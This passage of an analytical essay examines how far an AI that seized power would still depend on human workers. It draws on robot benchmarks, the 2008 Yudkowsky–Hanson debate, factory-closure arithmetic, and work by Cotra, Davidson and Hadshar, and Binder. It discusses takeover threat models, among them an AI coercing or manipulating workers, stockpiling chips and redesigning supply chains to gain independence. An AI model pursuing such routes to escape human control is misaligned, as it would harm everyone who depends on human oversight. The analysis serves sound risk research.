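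One task was to push a T-shaped block into position. All three agents solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction changed between trials. Extra robots also helped less than extra computers usually would. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, but the agents' computing use rose much faster than their speed. A superhuman researcher might waste fewer trials, but it would still need to run trials on a robot.

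The results on unfamiliar tasks vary enormously:

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, tested by Liu and colleagues | 500 simulated tasks, clock paused for thinking | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5, in *OpenRUA* | Multi-step jobs in simulated kitchens | 28% |
| A reasoning model, in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) | 1,200 attempts in a simulator new to it | 37%, up from 5% before robot training |
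| GR00T 2, described by Docca | 50 tasks without demonstrations | 40 tasks done at least once |
| The robot model in *Open-HumanWAM* | 50 simulated tasks | 14% |

These tests differ too much to rank the models, but it is still surprising that a general-purpose language model has the highest figure, ahead of models that companies built for robots. Liu and colleagues note that coding agents have also overtaken specialised robot models on several other benchmarks. That would be hard to explain if physical skill had little to do with reasoning.

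### How large is the gap at the end of 2026?

The lag depends on which part of physical skill one measures. The best models are already much faster than people without robotics training at connecting to a robot, reading its sensors and programming simple behaviour. They are probably close to an ordinary adult at deciding what a robot should do next, at least for short tasks on a table. They are clearly worse at handling objects. The best model still fails about one in seven tabletop tasks in a simulator that waits for its commands, even though AI can prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove.

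One failure in seven matters a lot in a factory. If assembling a sensor took ten steps of that difficulty and the robot couldn't correct its mistakes, only 22% of the sensors would come out right. The pin experiment shows that hours of practice on one task can make a robot far more reliable, so an AI could already train robots for a production line with a fixed set of jobs, but it couldn't yet send them to repair whatever broke.

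The lag is hard to express in years. In less than a year, models went from failing to connect to a robot dog to connecting within minutes, so a lag of decades is hard to defend for simple grasping. There has been no comparable jump in touch. Liu and colleagues found that better models were barely better at handling cloth, and the robots in these tests mostly had simple two-fingered grippers. Some companies are now working on the rest of the body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model for controlling a robot from its feet to its fingertips.

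### What would show that the gap is closing?

The best evidence would be a new general-purpose model that beat its predecessor on unfamiliar physical tasks without extra training on robots. Project Fetch fits this description, apart from the ball. The improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra may fit it too, but if OpenAI trained the newer model on similar robot tasks, the gain would come more from practice than from intelligence.

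If each new skill needed fewer real trials, that would also be evidence that research could give an AI physical skill, because thought would be replacing physical work. It would also be evidence if success on real robots kept up with success in simulation. Liu and colleagues have a first result of this kind. They trained a small open-source model entirely in simulation, raised its success rate on their test from 0.8% to 21.2%, and found that it could complete some tasks on a real arm.

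The claim would be less plausible if robots improved only as fast as companies collected robot data, however capable the models became. It would also be less plausible if failures continued to cluster after the robot touched an object, since this would suggest that the models could work out what the job required but still couldn't do it.

The robot will cause some failures, and remote control offers a simple way to identify them. Researchers could time an AI and a practised human operator as each used the same robot to attempt the same unfamiliar repair. If only the human succeeded, the AI would lack the skill to control the robot, and better research might provide it. If both failed at a repair that the operator could do by hand, somebody would have to build a better robot.

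## What would it take to do without human industry?

A robot that could repair anything would still wear out, and so would the chips running the AI that controlled it. At present, making replacements takes mines, refineries, power stations and chip factories in many countries, all of which depend on human workers. An AI that seized power while it still needed those workers would keep power only as long as they cooperated, willingly or under threat. To do without them, the AI would need an industry that could make everything it used up.

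### The argument of 2008

The exchange about mail-order proteins was a small part of a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson in late 2008. On 27 November, Yudkowsky asked in an essay called "Total Nano Domination" why no company or country had ever used a lead in computing to take over the world.

He answered that a computer company controls too little of what it depends on. A firm with brilliant software still buys its chips from Intel and its electricity from a utility, and it can't improve either. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%.

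A factory that built things atom by atom could take its materials from its surroundings and make solar cells to power itself. Every improvement could then go into the next factory, so its owners could expand production exponentially without relying on the outside economy. Yudkowsky guessed that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because there would be no chip factories to make more, but that someone who received an advanced nanofactory and a library of designs might succeed.

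Yudkowsky then qualified this a good deal. Self-replication comes in degrees, he wrote, and a machine might make 90% or 99% of itself but still need "one last expensive computer chip". If 25 countries were racing, the others would be close behind when the leader achieved full self-replication, and they would still have their nuclear missiles. Self-copying robots also aren't weapons, so somebody would still have to design weapons.

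He also expected debugging to be hard. He thought Drexler had made cautious assumptions in his book *Nanosystems* except on this point, where Drexler assumed that a broken part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer and still need an immense amount of work to make the bits do what they want.

Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky", posted the same day, excerpts an essay he wrote in 1999. Autarky means economic self-sufficiency, and Hanson thinks futurists expect far too much of it because they picture the future as independent tribes. Enthusiasts imagine space colonies that make nearly everything they need, yet hardly anyone wants to build a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea, which would be easier. Small groups that trade remain far ahead of small isolated ones, even though both become more capable over time.

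In "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson gave one reason why large plants often outcompete small ones. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows roughly with its volume, while its cost grows roughly with its surface area. Cost therefore rises as the two-thirds power of output. A plant with a thousandth of the output costs a hundredth as much, so each unit is ten times as expensive.

This explains well why companies don't try to be self-sufficient, but it is a weaker argument about an actor that can't trade. During the Second World War, Germany made most of its aviation fuel from coal, although imported oil would have been much cheaper. An AI cut off from human suppliers might also accept a tenfold cost.

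Hanson's doubts about automation have a similar limit. He said it was not obvious that fully automated manufacturing was feasible "in the absence of full AI", but a superintelligence would be full AI. His remark that producers often don't know how they achieve their quality would still apply.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less in the comments than in their essays. Yudkowsky expected automation to increase gradually, with human operators looking after larger and larger systems until some systems needed no operators. Hanson agreed that the change would probably be gradual, but added that automated plants could still specialise and ship parts to one another. If one AI ran all the plants, this specialisation would not make it dependent on people, but it would have to defend its mines, roads and factories, which are much harder to hide than a nanofactory in a basement.

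Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* separates several abilities that people tend to combine in the word "nanotechnology". A plant might place atoms precisely without being able to make many kinds of product, and a versatile plant might still be unable to copy itself. Hanson wrote that the first owner of a self-copying plant could gain a large and sudden advantage. How large and sudden would depend on how cheap production already was, how long each copy took, how far behind rivals were, and whether designs for useful products were ready. An AI with only a computer could prepare the designs in advance, but the time per copy would depend on the machines.

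### How much must a factory make for itself?

Engineers studied this question well before 2008. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a NASA summer study that considered a self-replicating factory on the Moon. Freitas (1981) outlined one that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". The Moon is a useful test case because every part the factory can't make has to come from Earth by rocket.

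The central idea is closure, which means that a factory's output includes all the components and inputs the factory itself needs (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). A factory that lacks closure needs outside help to replicate fully.

Suppose a factory makes a share *c* of each copy of itself and imports the rest. Imports worth one whole factory are then enough for

1 / (1 − *c*)

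copies. At 90% closure that is ten copies, and at 99% it is a hundred.

Now suppose that each factory can build one copy of itself a year, and that the outside world supplies one factory's worth of the missing parts each year. The factories can't save unused parts for later.

| Closure | Most copies per year | Factories after 10 years | Factories after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 11 | 21 |
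| 90% | 10 | 76 | 176 |
| 99% | 100 | 428 | 1,428 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,024 | 11,024 |
| 100% | No limit | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The number of factories doubles every year until they need more imported parts than they can get. After that, it rises by the same amount each year. This yearly increase is bigger if the factories make a larger share of their own parts, but the doubling continues only if they make all of them.

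For a limited goal, though, nearly complete closure can be just as good as full closure. After ten years, there are as many factories with 99.9% closure as with 100%. An AI that needed a thousand factories rather than a million could therefore leave the last 0.1% to human suppliers for a long time.

It could also stockpile the missing parts. At 99% closure, ten factories' worth of parts would be enough for a thousand copies. Chips are an obvious choice because they are small and light. But AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* gives the processors that run AI a life of about five to seven years, so a stockpile would give the AI several years to learn to make its own.

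Imports can also grow. A factory with 90% closure that sells useful products can buy more parts every year, and it can keep growing exponentially as long as its suppliers are able and willing to keep up. Low closure matters most when suppliers refuse to sell to the factory.

Binder uses the same arithmetic to argue that a few jobs that machines can't do would not hold back an automated economy for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. He expects machines to have learned that task by then. The argument assumes that people are willing to do the remaining work. If they went on strike, they could stop the whole economy, including the 95% of tasks that machines had taken over.

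A percentage can also obscure which parts are hardest to make. Most of a factory's weight is steel and concrete, so one that made 99% of itself by weight might still make none of its chips.

### The chip factory

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has proposed a milestone that amounts to complete closure for AI. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first it would have to maintain its power supply and buildings. Later it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips on them and build new power stations.

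In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about how soon AI will be able to do without human industry. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge of particular machines. Lee's example applies Hanson's point about quality to chips, the product an AI needs most.

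Cotra argues that demand for chips is so high that companies will want to automate this work, so by then they will have trained AI systems to do it. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. If companies do the training, the AI gets its skill from people who chose to give it access to their factories. Learning by trial and error depends more on the AI's research skill, but the AI still has to control a chip factory while it learns.

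Redesign might help more than either. The present supply chain is complicated partly because manufacturers want chips to be cheap. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons can make very fine patterns and are much simpler than the most advanced optical machines, but they are far too slow for mass production. An AI that valued independence more than low cost could compensate by building enormous numbers of them. It would need a great deal of floor space and electricity, but fewer specialised suppliers. Redesign is probably the best way for research skill to improve closure, because it can eliminate the need for a part the factory would otherwise have to import.

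Cotra also points out that an AI might be able to become self-sufficient but not yet be so. If everyone died while people were still maintaining the power stations, the AI might be unable to build and deploy enough robots before the power failed. In Bostrom's terms, a self-sufficient industry could be within the AI's indirect reach but take longer to build than the AI's existing equipment would last.

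An AI might not need to replace all human industry to hold power. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour, but they have to persuade, pay or frighten their workers, so such an AI would rely on social manipulation and money as well as research.

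### Human workers first, robots later

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how an economy might get from human labour to complete closure. They wrote this research note for Forethought and call it rough. By an industrial explosion they mean a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They divide it into three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work while AI watches through cameras and microphones, advises each worker and reorganises whole factories.
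2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace the human workers, and together they can make more of themselves.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of products, faster than large machines could.

They expect physical growth to start after the rapid growth in AI's cognitive abilities, because cognitive tasks are easier to automate. The tasks that matter most for AI research are all done on computers and are less varied than physical work, and people have left far more records of how to do them.

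Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical growth to be slower. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. Robots also take longer to copy. A company can run millions of copies of an AI at once after training it, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots after perfecting one.

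The stage of AI-directed human labour requires no progress in robotics, so it could begin early. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, three from running every firm as well as the top firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. These factors multiply to twelve, which they round down to ten.

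Readers have raised several objections to this estimate. One is that it could be too low, because Davidson and Hadshar assume that workers' productivity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than average, coaching everyone to their level would achieve more. But studies of output have mostly found something close to a bell curve, except in elite intellectual jobs.

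Other objections suggest that ten is too high. Many office workers who lost their jobs might prefer living on benefits to working in a factory. Manual workers also greatly outnumber office workers worldwide, so even moving every office worker into manual work would not double the manual workforce. More output also takes more energy and raw materials, and even a perfectly coached worker can't get more parts out of a press that is already running at full speed. The factors for better workers and better firms may also overlap, since top firms do well partly because they employ good people.

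Even a threefold gain would be enormous by the standards of economic history, and AI would have produced it by thought alone. This is the best support for the note's derivation claim. But AI also depends on people most at this stage, because millions of workers would have to wear the sensors and follow the advice.

In the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar imagine a large network of factories making parts for one another's machines, rather than a single robot that copies itself. They estimate how fast such a system could double from the output of American manufacturing, which adds about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment, enough to reproduce the value of those assets in about two years. They think better management by AI could shorten this to roughly one year. Their main caveat is that some other kind of equipment or infrastructure might be harder to expand than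 robots and slow the whole system's growth.

### The input–output calculation

Binder made a more detailed estimate for his AI Frontiers article. He used input–output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. If *x* lists the output of each industry, the fastest growth an economy can sustain is the largest *g* for which

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *Ax* is the output that industries use up as materials, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gKx* adds new equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find *g* when there are many industries.

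The calculation is easy with only one industry. Suppose $100 of equipment produces $100 of goods a year, of which $40 goes on materials and $10 on replacing worn-out machines. The other $50 can become new equipment, which is 50% growth a year. With continuous reinvestment, output doubles in about 1.4 years.

Real economies grow much more slowly because they consume most of what they make, and because there would be nobody to operate the extra machines. Binder removes both limits by assuming that robots and computers do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything. He also assumes American production methods from 2017 and no new technology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), the technical version of his argument, he allows for construction delays and harder mining. Output then doubles in 1.2 years if factories run at the rate they could sustain in an emergency, and in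 nine months if they never stop. According to his article, doubling would take about 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output.

The cost of robots hardly affects the doubling time, because most of that time goes into making ordinary machinery, metals and buildings. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, an economy that ran its equipment at today's rates would double in just over two years, not counting delays.

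Today's economy is badly suited to this kind of growth because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder finds that the first doubling of energy production would take about four years and the second about two. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* drops the assumption that robots would use methods designed for expensive human workers. Older factories used more labour and less machinery, so some methods from 1947 would suit an economy in which labour was almost free. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

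Some readers of the series doubted that chip production could keep up. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment required, and that an economy can compensate for long construction times by expanding the industry further. He admitted that a chip shortage might not show up in the tables because chips are counted within a larger category. An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States is much more pessimistic in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. He estimates that even if humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, chip output would grow by 8.4% to 9.1% a year over the next two or three years, compared with 7% without them. At 9.1%, output takes eight years to double. Both could be right, since the engineer's estimate covers the next few years at existing factories, while Binder describes an economy already rebuilt for growth.

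The bigger difficulty for an AI seeking independence is that Binder assumes closure from the start. He ignores trade, so in his model the United States makes everything it needs. In reality it buys its most advanced chip-printing machines from the Netherlands and many of its chips from Taiwan. The tables also add up dollar values, which can hide the importance of a cheap but indispensable part. His result is therefore a good estimate of how quickly a complete industrial system could copy itself, but it doesn't explain how an AI would get one. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder about the series made a related criticism, that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but very little about how likely it was.

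Binder's model also shows how much a small start would delay growth. In a simplified version, investors put a fixed share of the country's income into an automated sector every year. If they invest 13% of national income, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it doubles in about 12 years, because exponential growth makes up for most of the difference. By the same formula, a share a thousand times smaller than 0.1% would add only about another decade.

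But 0.1% of American income is already around $30 billion a year, and a thousandth of that, $30 million, would not buy a chip factory. A leading one costs roughly $20 billion, and no one can build a working miniature for $20 million. With present technology, a small seed can't come close to complete closure. An AI with one accomplice would have to either invent production methods that work on a tiny scale or get control of a large part of an existing economy.

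### When does nanotechnology arrive?

In Bostrom's takeover story, the AI gets nanotechnology almost at once. This gives it closure (production equipment that can make all its own parts), speed and weapons together, so it never has to run a steelworks.

Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology last, as does Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* In both accounts, AI first makes human industry more productive, then replaces its workers with robots, and only later builds with atomic precision. People would see this happening for years, and they could refuse to cooperate for much of that time.

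The order isn't certain. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, before any industrial explosion. Cotra also treats this as a separate route to self-sufficiency, in which a superintelligence directs people and robots in a laboratory until they produce small self-replicating machines. If that worked, the AI could skip most of the robot stage. But Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that living things don't show that self-replication is easy, because evolution builds it into all of them.

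Cotra's account of the usual route is close to the derivation claim. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she expects AI to take over AI research first and to come out of that able to learn physical skills from very little data. Taking over the production of chips and power would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and "manufacturing enough actuators". That may be true, but in Binder's model, manufacturing enough actuators is most of the work and takes years.

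Davidson and Hadshar also say that some technologies may not advance much faster until the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers need physical infrastructure for their experiments. If nanotechnology is one of these technologies, an AI would need a large robot industry to invent the machines that, in Bostrom's story, make such an industry unnecessary.
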